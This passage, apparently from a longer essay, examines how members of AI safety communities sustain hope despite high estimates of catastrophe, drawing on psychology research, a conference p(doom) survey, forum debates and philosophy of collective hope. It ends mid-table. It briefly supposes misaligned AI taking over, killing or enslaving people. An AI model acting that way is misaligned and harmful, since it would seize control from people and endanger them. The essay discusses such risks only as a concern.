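Psychologists have also run large trials that test many messages on the same outcomes, which makes the messages easier to compare. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Some asked participants to think about the future, and others were meant to persuade them that their actions have an effect. The approaches that stressed social relevance were the most effective at getting people to share news articles about the climate.

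*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested another 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. It measured more demanding actions than most earlier studies had, including whether people wrote a letter to their representative in Congress, which the researchers then delivered. The most consistently successful approach told participants about campaigns that had worked, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in getting climate policies into the Inflation Reduction Act, and said that taking action would make them happier and bring them closer to other people. This raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, much more than most hopeful messages do.

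Either belief in the group's power or the promise of good company may explain that success, because the intervention offered both. The difference matters for a project with poor odds, because a message about past victories won't convince members who think their own campaign is likely to lose, but they can still enjoy one another's company. Another of the 17 approaches used stories meant to arouse hope and anger together, and it was not the most effective.

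*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues), an earlier trial in 63 countries, found that none of its interventions increased tree planting, the most effortful behaviour it measured, and that several reduced it. This is a reason to be careful about generalising from easy actions. A few minutes of encouragement that doesn't get people to plant more trees is unlikely to keep them working at a difficult job.

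*When Does Hope Drive Social Change?* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that hope usually goes with support for social change, but more strongly under certain conditions. Two of these conditions can hold even for people who expect the worst. The link is stronger when people think success is possible, but not when they think it is probable, and it is stronger when they are also afraid or angry. Fear and hope are therefore compatible, although climate activists who argue over which to encourage sometimes assume otherwise. In an earlier survey about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Cohen-Chen and Pliskin found no correlation between long-term hope and long-term fear, so a person can evidently feel a lot of both.

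*Against the odds* (2019), which reports two studies of climate action, supports the first of these conditions. People who cared a great deal about the outcome became hopeful once success seemed possible, and further increases in the probability of success added little to their hope. Those who became hopeful were more supportive of action. People who cared less did not respond this way. This is probably the most encouraging finding for AI safety communities, because their members care a great deal about an outcome that many of them consider unlikely.

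### Acting without expecting to win

People sometimes keep protesting when they don't expect it to work. Psychologists who study protest have long thought that several other motives contribute, and van Zomeren and his co-authors measured them alongside hope in their first climate experiment. The table shows how strongly each motive correlated with people's intention to take part in collective action, such as a protest.

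| Motive | What it means | Correlation with intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Seeing climate change as a matter of right and wrong | 0.52 |
| Anger | Being angry with those responsible for climate change | 0.48 |
| Participative efficacy | Believing that one's own part in a group effort makes a difference | 0.46 |
| Identity | Feeling tied to Americans who share one's opinion on climate change | 0.45 |
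| Group efficacy | Believing that Americans can solve the problem together | 0.30 |
| Hope | Feeling hopeful about solving the problem | 0.19 |

When van Zomeren and colleagues put four of these motives into one statistical model, moral conviction, anger and identity each still predicted the intention to act, but group efficacy no longer did. Someone who doubted that Americans could solve the problem might therefore be willing to protest if she was angry enough or thought it was her duty.

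People who identified with others who shared their opinion were more willing to act, while feeling tied to Americans in general had almost no relation to willingness. For members of AI safety communities, a shared opinion about the danger could be a reason to keep going that doesn't depend on the odds of success. Loyalty to particular colleagues may be a stronger reason, but the experiment didn't measure it.

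These are correlations from a single online survey whose typical participant was not an activist. The average intention to act was only 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 6. People who scored high on hope also mostly scored high on group efficacy (the correlation was 0.78), so it is hard to tell which of the two accounted for their intention to act.

Protest under repression is a tougher test of whether hope keeps people acting, because the chances of success are poor and the consequences can be terrible. In a study that Cohen-Chen and Pliskin summarise, Hasan-Aslih and colleagues questioned 429 Palestinians living under occupation in the West Bank. After setbacks in their struggle, most still wanted to feel hope, but only those who believed that Palestinians could bring about change (group efficacy) felt it. Wanting to feel hope did not by itself make anyone readier to act. People in the West Bank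 seemed to need group efficacy before they could hope, whereas the British and American experiments found that people needed hope before group efficacy could motivate them. Hope and group efficacy may therefore depend on each other. If so, a movement that loses one is likely to lose both, and urging its members to be more hopeful won't restore either.

*The Impact of Perceived Grievances and Past Participation on Individual Mobility* (2026) draws on a survey of 980 university students in Iran. Students who had protested before were more inclined to do so again, partly because they had more faith in what protest could achieve, and this link was stronger among the hopeful. But among more hopeful students, those with a strong sense of grievance also tended to be angry and to think about emigrating. Hope for a better life can be a reason to leave a movement as well as to stay in it.

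Repression can also motivate people to act. A bystander who sees the police beat protesters may join the protest out of outrage, without considering its chances of success. But it matters which emotion takes over. Cohen-Chen and Pliskin report that during Israel's social protests of 2011, people who felt hope for change or anger at the government were more inclined to take lawful or socially accepted action, while those who hated the government were more inclined to break the accepted rules. A group that replaced hope with hatred might stay just as active but do things its other members could not defend.

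Environmental activists who believe that catastrophe is already under way would be the closest comparison to people in AI safety who expect to fail, but psychologists have hardly studied these activists. Only one of the 46 studies in *Hopium or empowering hope?* sampled climate activists. Most of the others sampled students or the general public, who tend to be somewhat worried and not very involved. Rita Wong's account of the Healing Walk is a closer match than most of these studies. She could see the damage to the land, and the other walkers kept her from despair.

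Climate damage increases with each bit of warming, so an activist who has given up on one target may still expect to achieve something by working to prevent the next half a degree. A safety researcher can think the same way about many harms from AI, but not about extinction, which leaves no lesser aim to fall back on.

Some people also seem to work well by expecting the worst. Defensive pessimists, as psychologists call them, imagine what could go wrong and then try to prevent it. According to Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), research has often found that they do about as well as optimists but enjoy themselves less. The research also suggests that they respond well to clear information about a threat if it comes with guidance on what they can do. In this, they sound a lot like good safety engineers. But according to the article, there are no data on how defensive pessimists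 cope with collective problems. A person may have less control over those problems than over the result of an exam.

### Years of skilled work

All the non-experimental surveys in *Hopium or empowering hope?* questioned people only once, and 21 of the 24 experiments measured engagement immediately after the attempt to raise hope. A short-term effect tells us little about a researcher who spends ten years on AI safety, since her hope may rise and fall many times. Small effects could add up over those years, or she could get used to the encouragement.

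A few studies have followed people for longer. Russell and colleagues, whose work Cohen-Chen and Pliskin describe, questioned people repeatedly over a year of the COVID-19 pandemic and again six months later. People were more willing to wear masks and keep their distance for the sake of others at times when they felt more hope. The study compared the same people at different times, so the result isn't just due to hopeful people being more cooperative in general. Good news about vaccines could still have affected both their hope and their behaviour.

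Goldenberg and colleagues ran a five-hour workshop that taught Jewish Israelis that groups can change. Six months later, participants were still more hopeful than people who had not attended, and more willing to make concessions to the Palestinians. So hope can last when the intervention is more than a paragraph of text. The workshop taught people something about how groups behave rather than simply encouraging them to be hopeful, and Stitzlein would take the same approach.

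Friends and colleagues may give people hope that short messages don't. *With a little help from my friends* starts from the finding that media messages do little to make people hopeful about acting, and looks at social support as another source of hope. McGeer would expect social support to work. It is also a more realistic source of hope than a series of encouraging articles for members of a research group, who see one another most days.

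These findings are also difficult to apply to research, because psychologists who study protest usually count more participation as a success, but more hours in the laboratory are not always better. Cohen-Chen and Pliskin discuss an experiment in which Luo and colleagues reduced investors' hope, which made them more willing to sell shares that were losing money. A hopeful research team could likewise keep using a failing method for too long. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they remember earlier delays, and Cohen-Chen and Pliskin attribute this partly to hopeful reasoning.

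Research often requires people to endure long stretches in which nothing works. In an experiment by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, people kept their hands in painfully cold water for much longer if they had reliable information about how much time was left. Cohen-Chen and Pliskin take this as a warning that hope can help people tolerate conditions they ought to change. Hope could equally help a team get through a difficult year. But Breznitz's volunteers knew when the pain would stop, and nobody can tell AI safety researchers when their difficulties will end.

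*Weaving the tapestry of hope*, an editorial on the state of the field, says that most research on hope in groups comes from long-running conflicts and that psychologists still need to learn how people sustain collective hope. A better study for this question would follow a few hundred safety researchers for several years, survey them every few months about their hope, anger, sense of duty and p(doom), record who left and why, and have outsiders judge the quality of the work. It would have to include people who had just joined, since anyone who has been in the field for ten years has already found some way to keep going.

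## What members of AI safety communities believe and how they talk about hope

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only conference, asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The survey shows what some influential people in the field believed at one point in time. Nobody has yet followed a few hundred safety researchers through years of work.

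These people agree that the danger is serious, but their estimates of its size vary widely. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more.

### How grim the estimates are

At least half of the 59 respondents thought humanity was more likely than not to avoid extinction and disempowerment, which makes them optimists if avoiding both counts as a good outcome. Nobody answered 0 or 100 percent, so all of them could have minimal hope. About one in seven answered 70 percent or more.

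Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, even if humans were no longer in charge.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on how they define doom. In an online discussion of the survey, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He also mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would eventually lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives about 9 percent, so his p(doom) could be either 35 or 9 percent, depending on whether doom means takeover or extinction.

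Expectations about timing explain little of the spread in risk estimates. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2033 AI would be capable of automating more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation.

### Whom the survey missed

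The main criticism of the survey was about who had been invited. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a set of views, recommended memos by central members of the same group, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, which seem more likely to have affected their spending priorities than their risk estimates.

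Another critic listed five groups that the summit might have underrepresented, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the campaign for a pause, academic machine learning and Anthropic. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented.

Including the missing groups would probably move the results in different directions. When a MIRI employee surveyed colleagues in about 2021, only five researchers replied, and they put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Adding five such people to the summit's 59 would raise the mean from 34 to about 38 percent. But in Field's survey, academics were much less worried than safety researchers. A more representative guest list might therefore leave the average about the same and spread the answers even further apart.

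Some estimates from outside the field are much lower. A forecasting tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who said zero. The tournament asked only about extinction, so its figures should be somewhat lower than the summit's, but the difference in wording can't explain such a wide gap.

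AI researchers in general may be getting more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. These researchers don't necessarily expect catastrophe, since someone with a p(doom) of 5 percent might think that risk is reason enough to slow down.

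### Death with dignity

Members who expect failure have argued in public for years about how to live with that expectation. In the best-known contribution, posted on 1 April 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the post's title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was real.

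Yudkowsky thought humanity was not going to solve alignment and would hardly try. He expected people to find aiming at survival demoralising, so he suggested they try instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so he did not mean that they should stop working.

Yudkowsky's scale is the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds therefore adds one unit. Someone who raises the chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.02 percent adds about one unit, and so does someone who raises it from 50 to 67 percent. The second increase is about 1,700 times as large in percentage points, but the two contributions are about equal on this scale, so a researcher who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still see her work as a meaningful contribution.

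The log-odds scale is better for motivation than for deciding how hard to work. A small gain in log odds raises the probability of survival, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 percent, so effort that produces the same small gain in log odds raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 percent. Yudkowsky recognised this, and said he had worked hardest when he thought the chances were around 50 percent, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

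He also thought nobody should act as if a clever plan will work just because everyone will die if it doesn't. People who reason this way seldom stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8 percent. He was equally opposed to lying to keep people's spirits up.

This is a practical objection to what Pettit calls substantial hope. Yudkowsky doubted that people could spend long acting as if the odds were better without losing track of their real estimate. He left room for minimal hope by allowing that his view of AI might be wrong in some helpful way. He thought people who had kept facing the facts would be best placed to take advantage of that, but advised them not to set their hearts on it.

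### Playing to your outs

Some readers took the post badly. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked how to cope. Within days, another replied on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place, that the slogan was itself bad for morale.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, her "outs", and prepare to draw one. The post accepts Yudkowsky's strategy and disputes only the frame of mind. It says that "dying with dignity" makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting, and argues that "hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive". This view of hope seems to resemble that of Bess, the patient in Martin's drug trial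 example who keeps going because a cure is possible.

A card player can know what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Several commenters thought this difference was dangerous, because someone who believes she has found the only way to survive may do something reckless to pursue it, and ruin other people's chances that she never noticed.

One commenter also doubted that the advice would work for a large group, imagining a hundred people with no common leadership, each playing to a different out and often getting in one another's way. This is a problem of organisation, but also a problem for the advice as a source of collective hope, because the hundred players lack the common aim and the promises that Lacelle-Webster's account requires.

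The post's defence was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A leading alignment researcher had apparently lost some motivation after hearing so often from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. This is second-hand evidence about one person, but the effect is plausible. Even accurate pessimism can reduce the chance of survival if it makes capable people stop trying.

Other replies offered comfort or a different forecast. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, also from April 2022, advised people to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly or alone. *Success without dignity* was more hopeful about the odds. It argued that if people aligned AI systems of roughly human ability, the world would change so much that almost any outcome would be possible.

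### Refusing to be comforted

Three years after the quick guide, the same writer, by then the parent of a baby daughter, published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). It compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness. The writer puts the chance that things go well at perhaps 3 or 5 percent and refuses to take hope from "there's a chance".

This parent does hope by the minimal definition, but rejects using a small chance as consolation. They distinguish legitimate ways of changing an unpleasant feeling, such as correcting a false belief or improving the situation, from illegitimate ones, such as believing something more pleasant or never thinking about the danger. They recommend letting grief exist alongside good meals and time with one's child. They also keep working in case one of their assumptions is wrong, which they call "creating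 space for miracles".

The guide also gives a reason to be careful with anybody's p(doom). It suggests that despair can distort a forecast, although people usually worry that hope will. Its author feels tempted to settle on certain doom, because uncertainty is harder to bear and bad news hurts less when there are no hopes to disappoint. The author adds that depression makes predictions gloomier and that gloomy predictions can cause depression.

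### A public appeal and a proposal to calm down

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that even if the more careful AI companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published with MIRI's Nate Soares in 2025, argues that the same danger is a reason for governments to stop all of them. Its final chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Unlike dying with dignity, which a researcher could pursue even if nobody listened, an international halt would need the support of a great many people outside the field.

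Some members were losing patience with using fear to win that support. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people in AI safety pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the world still felt much the same by 2028. In 2011 he had joined the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear thinking from which much of AI safety grew. He thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action.

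Valentine wrote that fear makes sense in a burning house, because the people inside can get out quickly, but that it only exhausts people in a house that is sinking into quicksand over decades. He thought fear also damaged people's morals, and he had seen people deceive others and treat outsiders as unimportant because they thought the stakes excused it.

Valentine also suspected that some of the fear came from early childhood pain that people projected onto the world. He admitted that this idea was hard to disprove. It has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because people whose fear comes from childhood pain can still be right about the danger.

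Many replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028* were about the date. Commenters noted that many forecasts centred on the 2030s, so an uneventful 2028 would not count against them. One added that a delay would be some evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but very little about how dangerous it will be. Valentine answered that he wanted some way to tell whether the situation was getting worse or people were just describing it in ever more alarming terms. That seems a fair request, and nobody in the discussion gave him a good test.

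Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, told Valentine that his timelines had recently lengthened by about a year and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". The relief may not have lasted, because in November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, predicted that an AI able to match the researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027.

### Have we already lost?

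In April 2026 a researcher who had worked on AI companies' safety commitments asked in a series of posts whether the AI safety community had already lost. *Have we already lost?* (2026) defines losing as the point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside the community's control. The researcher concluded that the community had not lost, but thought the situation looked much worse than it had two years earlier.

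The series evaluates events against a plan that many members shared in 2024. Companies would promise to pause if their models became dangerous, giving researchers time to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but not yet too powerful. With this help, researchers would solve the problems they could not solve alone. The table compares the situation in 2024 with the one in April 2026, as the series describes them.

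| Part of the plan | In 2024 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises | Voluntary commitments might lead to pauses | Most were vaguer than planned, and Anthropic had loosened its own |
| Time | Progress was fast, but nobody knew how fast | Almost complete automation of coding by 2028 had become a real possibility |
| Ambitious research | Several programmes might solve large parts of alignment | None had paid off in a big way |
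| Anthropic | It seemed to lag behind OpenAI | It was competitive, and employed most of the field's skilled people |
| Improvised safety methods | They might stop working as models improved | They had worked on more capable models than some people expected |
| American government | Some signs of progress on regulation | An administration that opposed "AI safety" by name |

The researcher had other reasons for answering no. Most people who work in AI don't want to die, and the American public distrusts the technology, though mainly because of jobs and electricity. Most government testing institutes and company safety teams had survived. The dangers had also become easier to demonstrate, for instance when Anthropic withheld a model because it was so good at exploiting software weaknesses.

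The series lists conditions for success and says which of them already exist, a method James would have recognised. Readers can therefore dispute each condition separately, as several commenters did. One worried that voters' actual demands might not reduce the risk of extinction, or might even increase it. Another noted that well-behaved models were weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast because they were consistent with it.

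Two other comments bear directly on collective hope. In one, the commenter said that the 2024 plan had belonged to a particular circle, and that others in the field had deliberately maintained different plans. In the second, the commenter objected to the definition of losing, because people outside the community might still be able to prevent a catastrophe after its own members no longer could. A member who accepts this can stop believing that her community can prevent a catastrophe and still hope that someone will. Psychologists who study protest would say that she has lost her sense of group efficacy, at least for her own group.

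### After the resignation

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he told the BBC that AI staff were "genuinely frightened" and that there was a strong chance that humanity would end soon if companies did not slow down. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) observed that earlier resignations by researchers over safety had attracted little notice. He thought the public was readier to listen this time because AI had visibly become more powerful, and that the most extreme estimates spread furthest because fear is the simplest story.

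People in the field don't always sound frightened, even when their estimates are frightening. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact. In November 2026, Shlegeris wrote, amid dry qualifications, that there was maybe a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether by killing or enslaving them or through the disruption around it. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why critics of data centres had so little to do with people who fear extinction.

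A calm tone is weak evidence of what someone feels. Researchers who discuss extinction every week may be used to it, or they may be trying not to sound hysterical. In 2022, Yudkowsky advised them to have any breakdown in private, arguing that public panic would discredit their beliefs.

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) uses "existential mood" for a public mood that depends on what people take for granted about extinction, such as whether it is possible, how likely it is and how soon it might happen. The idea helps to explain how a forecast can affect people who have never calculated a p(doom). But a writer who describes the mood of a whole period may be attributing a feeling to the period itself, as in Connor's example of the panicky market.

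At least one member has responded to the gloom by hoping that the future can be good even without the kind of alignment researchers want. Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, doubts that companies will pause and expects powerful AI without that alignment within about three years. She disagrees with people who say humanity will then have lost, because she thinks humans and AI systems might still flourish together. She also blames safety researchers for treating AI systems as enemies, and misses the days when people talked more about how good the future could be.

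### Workshops, retreats and the Solstice

Valentine missed those days too. He recalls that in 2011 new meetups were starting all over the world, and the organisation that later became MIRI was so busy with summer programmes that it got little research done. Its members helped set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to take over the teaching. People came to CFAR's first workshops partly because they feared AI, and partly because they hoped to become unusually sane and capable and to help the rest of humanity do the same.

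This looks like a collective hope on most accounts, because the members shared an aim, though a vague one, and met regularly to work on it. According to Valentine, the hope declined because the workshops were good at gathering impressive people but had no method for producing them. He thinks nothing replaced it, and that a community can't organise itself well around an outcome it wants to avoid. He compares this to taking a toxic marker from a toddler, who will be much happier to let go if someone offers her a colourful whisk.

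Valentine describes hope that lasted for years, which makes his account more useful here than another experiment that uses a hopeful paragraph. But it consists of one member's memories of his youth, so it can't stand in for a history of the field. Enthusiasm can also go wrong. Valentine says that CFAR's main contribution to AI safety was arguably to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI, which he counts as a cause of faster AI progress.

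Training programmes now do some of what the early workshops did. Stitzlein thinks people learn hope by trying things with others, and newcomers can do this in programmes such as MATS, where they spend weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. They may also learn where the jobs are. One respondent to the summit survey said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies, and thought this was fine but not enough.

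The Secular Solstice is closer to a religious service. At these midwinter gatherings, which began in New York in 2011, people in the rationalist community and related circles sing and listen to speeches. The room gradually darkens, stays dark for a while, and then the lights return. The gathering could well meet Stockdale's conditions for collective hope, because people sing about a shared future and affect one another's feelings. Lacelle-Webster might compare it to the candlelit crowd on Castro Street, who looked for hope together but made no plans together. There is little systematic evidence about whether people leave more hopeful or how long the feeling lasts.

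People can also feel comforted without becoming more hopeful. At a retreat in about 2015, Valentine told one of the facilitators that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The man said he didn't understand everything but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started to cry. Afterward he felt better and cared for, though he was no more able to prevent a catastrophe. Unlike Rita Wong on the Healing Walk, he doesn't say that the company made him more hopeful.

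### Burnout and departures

Nobody seems to have good figures on burnout in AI safety. Most of the evidence is self-reports, and people who are burned out may be more likely to write about it or too tired to do so. Yudkowsky and Valentine both say they have burned out. By 2023 a LessWrong member had compiled a list of mental health resources for people worried about alignment, and readers rated it highly, which suggests that people need help but doesn't show how many.

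Several employees of AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI models, took leave because of psychological difficulties, according to a Financial Times story of 22 September 2026. The Korean article *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee, 2026) summarises the story, which links anxiety and exhaustion among researchers to studying the dangers of AI directly. Judging whether the work is unusually harmful would require knowing how many people the institute employs and how often staff in other demanding government jobs take leave for similar reasons.

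Departures are even harder to interpret. Coxon could have been in excellent health and left for the reasons he gave, while someone who is exhausted might stay for the salary or out of loyalty to colleagues.

Valentine's critics disagreed about what causes burnout. One man who worked 50 to 70 hours a week said that his effort hardly depended on when he expected powerful AI to arrive, and that his worst periods had more to do with his immediate surroundings. Another commenter warned him that consultants and bankers say much the same before they collapse. A third thought that people burn out because their effort stops producing results they can feel good about, not because of long hours. If that is right, safety researchers would be especially at risk, since they may never be able to tell whether their work prevented a catastrophe.

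## Whether a community can hope when many of its members expect failure

Some safety researchers expect their field to fail. It seems a short step from there to saying that the community as a whole has no hope. The reasoning might go like this:

1. A group hopes for something only if enough of its members hope for it.
2. Someone who thinks success very unlikely does not hope for it.
3. Many members of AI safety communities think success very unlikely.

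Therefore, AI safety communities do not hope to succeed.

The argument has a gap, because many members could lack hope while enough others still had it. If a group needed at least half its members to hope, it could still hope when a third of its members expected failure. To close the gap, premise 3 has to mean that so many members think success very unlikely that too few are left for the group to hope. Even then, each premise is doubtful.

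### Sharing a hope that one lacks alone

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton's classic statement of the view behind premise 1. Quinton held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions, we just mean that all or most industrial workers are. Shokri defends a more demanding majority rule for group belief. A sufficient majority must believe the claim in light of considerations that concern the group, and must also believe that most of the others do.

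If the same rule applied to hope, a group could fail to hope because its members misjudged one another. Members who mainly read the most extreme estimates of AI risk might conclude that their colleagues had given up, even if nearly all of them were still hopeful.

Stockdale holds that someone can share in a collective hope without hoping as an individual, which also counts against premise 1. She and a male ally might have no hope of their own that sexist oppression will ever end, yet both may find at a march that they share the movement's hope.

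Stockdale's example is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because anyone who catches the crowd's hope does feel hopeful while it lasts, and her own conditions require at least some people to share the hope. A group whose members never felt hopeful, even together, would have no collective hope on her account. The example is better evidence that asking people one at a time can miss hope they feel in a group. A researcher could give a p(doom) of 80 percent in an online survey in the morning and leave a workshop that afternoon feeling hopeful.

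Gilbert's theory of joint commitment is a bigger challenge to the premise, because it implies that a group can have a goal that none of its members has. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) imagines that Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up, and José plans to complain about his knee. Neither personally aims to reach the bank, but getting there is still their goal as a pair.

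Gilbert explains this by saying that Marta and José are jointly committed to endorsing the goal "as a body", so together they must act as a single person with that goal would. People form such a commitment when they openly express their readiness for it and all of them know that they have done so. If José stops in the street, Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking, but a passer-by does not.

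On this view, a tired researcher who no longer cares much about her team's goal still has a reason to come to work, because she owes it to her colleagues. But having a goal is different from hoping to achieve it. Stockdale describes protesters who try to stop a pipeline out of duty, without hoping to succeed. The group would also have to treat success as possible for its joint commitment to count as even a minimal hope. Pessimistic members could agree to that, since a p(doom) of 95 percent still leaves some chance of success.

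It is less clear that AI safety communities have made a joint commitment. A research team has, and Gilbert allows that people can make one without knowing each other personally. But they still have to express their readiness to one another in some way, and a campaigner for a pause and an engineer at the company she is campaigning against have probably never done so. Some researchers also doubt that joint action requires commitment, and ordinary people's answers to their test cases did not support the idea. Gilbert's account is therefore a good reason to reject premise 1 for teams and organisations, but a weaker one for the field as a whole.

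A group may need hope less than people assume if it can pursue an end without it. Stockdale quotes the philosopher Sally Scholz, who calls hope "the only necessary feeling for political solidarity", and replies that some movements begin because people have lost hope. Me Too grew partly out of the belief that courts and employers would never help survivors of sexual violence.

### Acting as if the odds were good

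Premise 2, that someone who thinks success is very unlikely doesn't hope for it, is false on the minimal definition, which sets no lower limit on the odds. It could still be true of a more demanding kind of hope. In *Hoping and Intending*, Mason (2021) discusses a person who says she hopes to win a competition but has bought a ticket home that leaves before the final round and can't afford another. She wants to win and thinks it's possible, but Mason finds her claim insincere or confused. In Mason's account, hoping for something means valuing it, regarding it as uncertain, and shaping one's intentions accordingly.

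Mason sets no minimum probability for hope. In her view, hope depends on whether the outcome affects a person's plans, which it can do even if the person has no control over it. She cites the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps and wrote about talking a fellow prisoner out of suicide by reminding him that he might see his child again. The man could do little to make this happen, but the possibility gave him a reason to stay alive. Similarly, a researcher with a p(doom) of 90 percent who saves for her retirement is making a plan that is useful only if the world survives. If she gave up her work and all her plans, she would no longer have hope in Mason's sense, even if her p(doom) stayed at 90 percent.

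Pettit's substantial hope is a strategy for people who might otherwise give up. Pettit introduces it in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) by comparing it to budgeting for building work. A homeowner who has agreed on a price of $100,000 with a builder is usually advised to plan as if the work will cost $110,000. Whatever she believes it will cost, she uses the higher figure to decide what else she can afford. Keeping to that figure also makes her plans steadier, because she won't order a more expensive sofa whenever the price of timber falls.

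Pettit thinks hope works in the same way, but protects people from losing heart. Someone who thinks her project has a 10 percent chance of success may find this so depressing that she hardly tries, which lowers the chance further. If she acts as though the chance were good, she can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Pettit doesn't think she is deceiving herself, because she can admit what she believes about the odds and explain why she isn't acting on it.

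The comparison with building work leaves out a risk. If the homeowner's assumption is wrong, she has $10,000 left over, but a research team that wrongly assumes its method will work may have nothing else to use. Substantial hope is therefore a better guide to how hard to try than to what to rely on. A safety team could be hopeful when deciding whether to spend another year on a method, but assume the worst when the company asks whether the method makes a new model safe to release.

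Pettit thinks groups adopt substantial hope all the time. People will usually do their part in a joint effort only if they feel fairly sure that others will do theirs and that the effort will work. The evidence about other people is rarely steady enough to give them that confidence, so members make what he calls a ceremony of agreeing to act as if everyone will contribute and the effort will succeed. He thinks groups typically fall apart when members go back to relying on their private estimates, or come to believe that others have.

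People in AI safety often publish their personal estimates of p(doom). This need not destroy the group's hope, since on Pettit's account a person can hope while being open about the odds. But a member with a p(doom) of 95 percent may struggle to act as if the group's efforts will succeed. She will find it much easier to act as if her colleagues will do their share, because she can see them doing it. James's train passengers had no such evidence about one another. A group that assumes only that everyone will contribute has less than Pettit's substantial hope, but it may have enough hope to keep working.

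### How many members expect to fail

The survey at the Summit on Existential Security is evidence against premise 3, that many members think success is very unlikely. At least half of the respondents gave humanity a 75 percent chance or better of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment. Even a p(doom) of 70 percent leaves a 30 percent chance of success, which most people wouldn't call very unlikely. The premise may be true of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it is probably false of AI safety communities in general, if success means that the world avoids doom.

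People who ask whether a group hopes to succeed often mean success through the group's own efforts. A member with a p(doom) of 5 percent might think this kind of success unlikely, because she thinks the world will probably be fine whatever her community does. Far more members may think success unlikely in this sense than expect a bad outcome.

### Five estimates and one project

A group of five people might estimate p(doom) at 5, 14, 25, 50 and 95 percent, which are the lowest answer, the three quartiles and the highest answer in the summit survey. The mean is 37.8 percent, about 12 points from the nearest member's estimate. Reporting that figure as what the group thinks would attribute to it an opinion that all five members reject.

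Suppose the five estimates describe what will happen if the group stops working together, and each member thinks that working together would lower the risk by two percentage points.

| Member | p(doom) without joint work | p(doom) with joint work | Chance of avoiding doom with joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 3% | 97% |
| Ben | 14% | 12% | 88% |
| Carla | 25% | 23% | 77% |
| Dev | 50% | 48% | 52% |
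| Esther | 95% | 93% | 7% |

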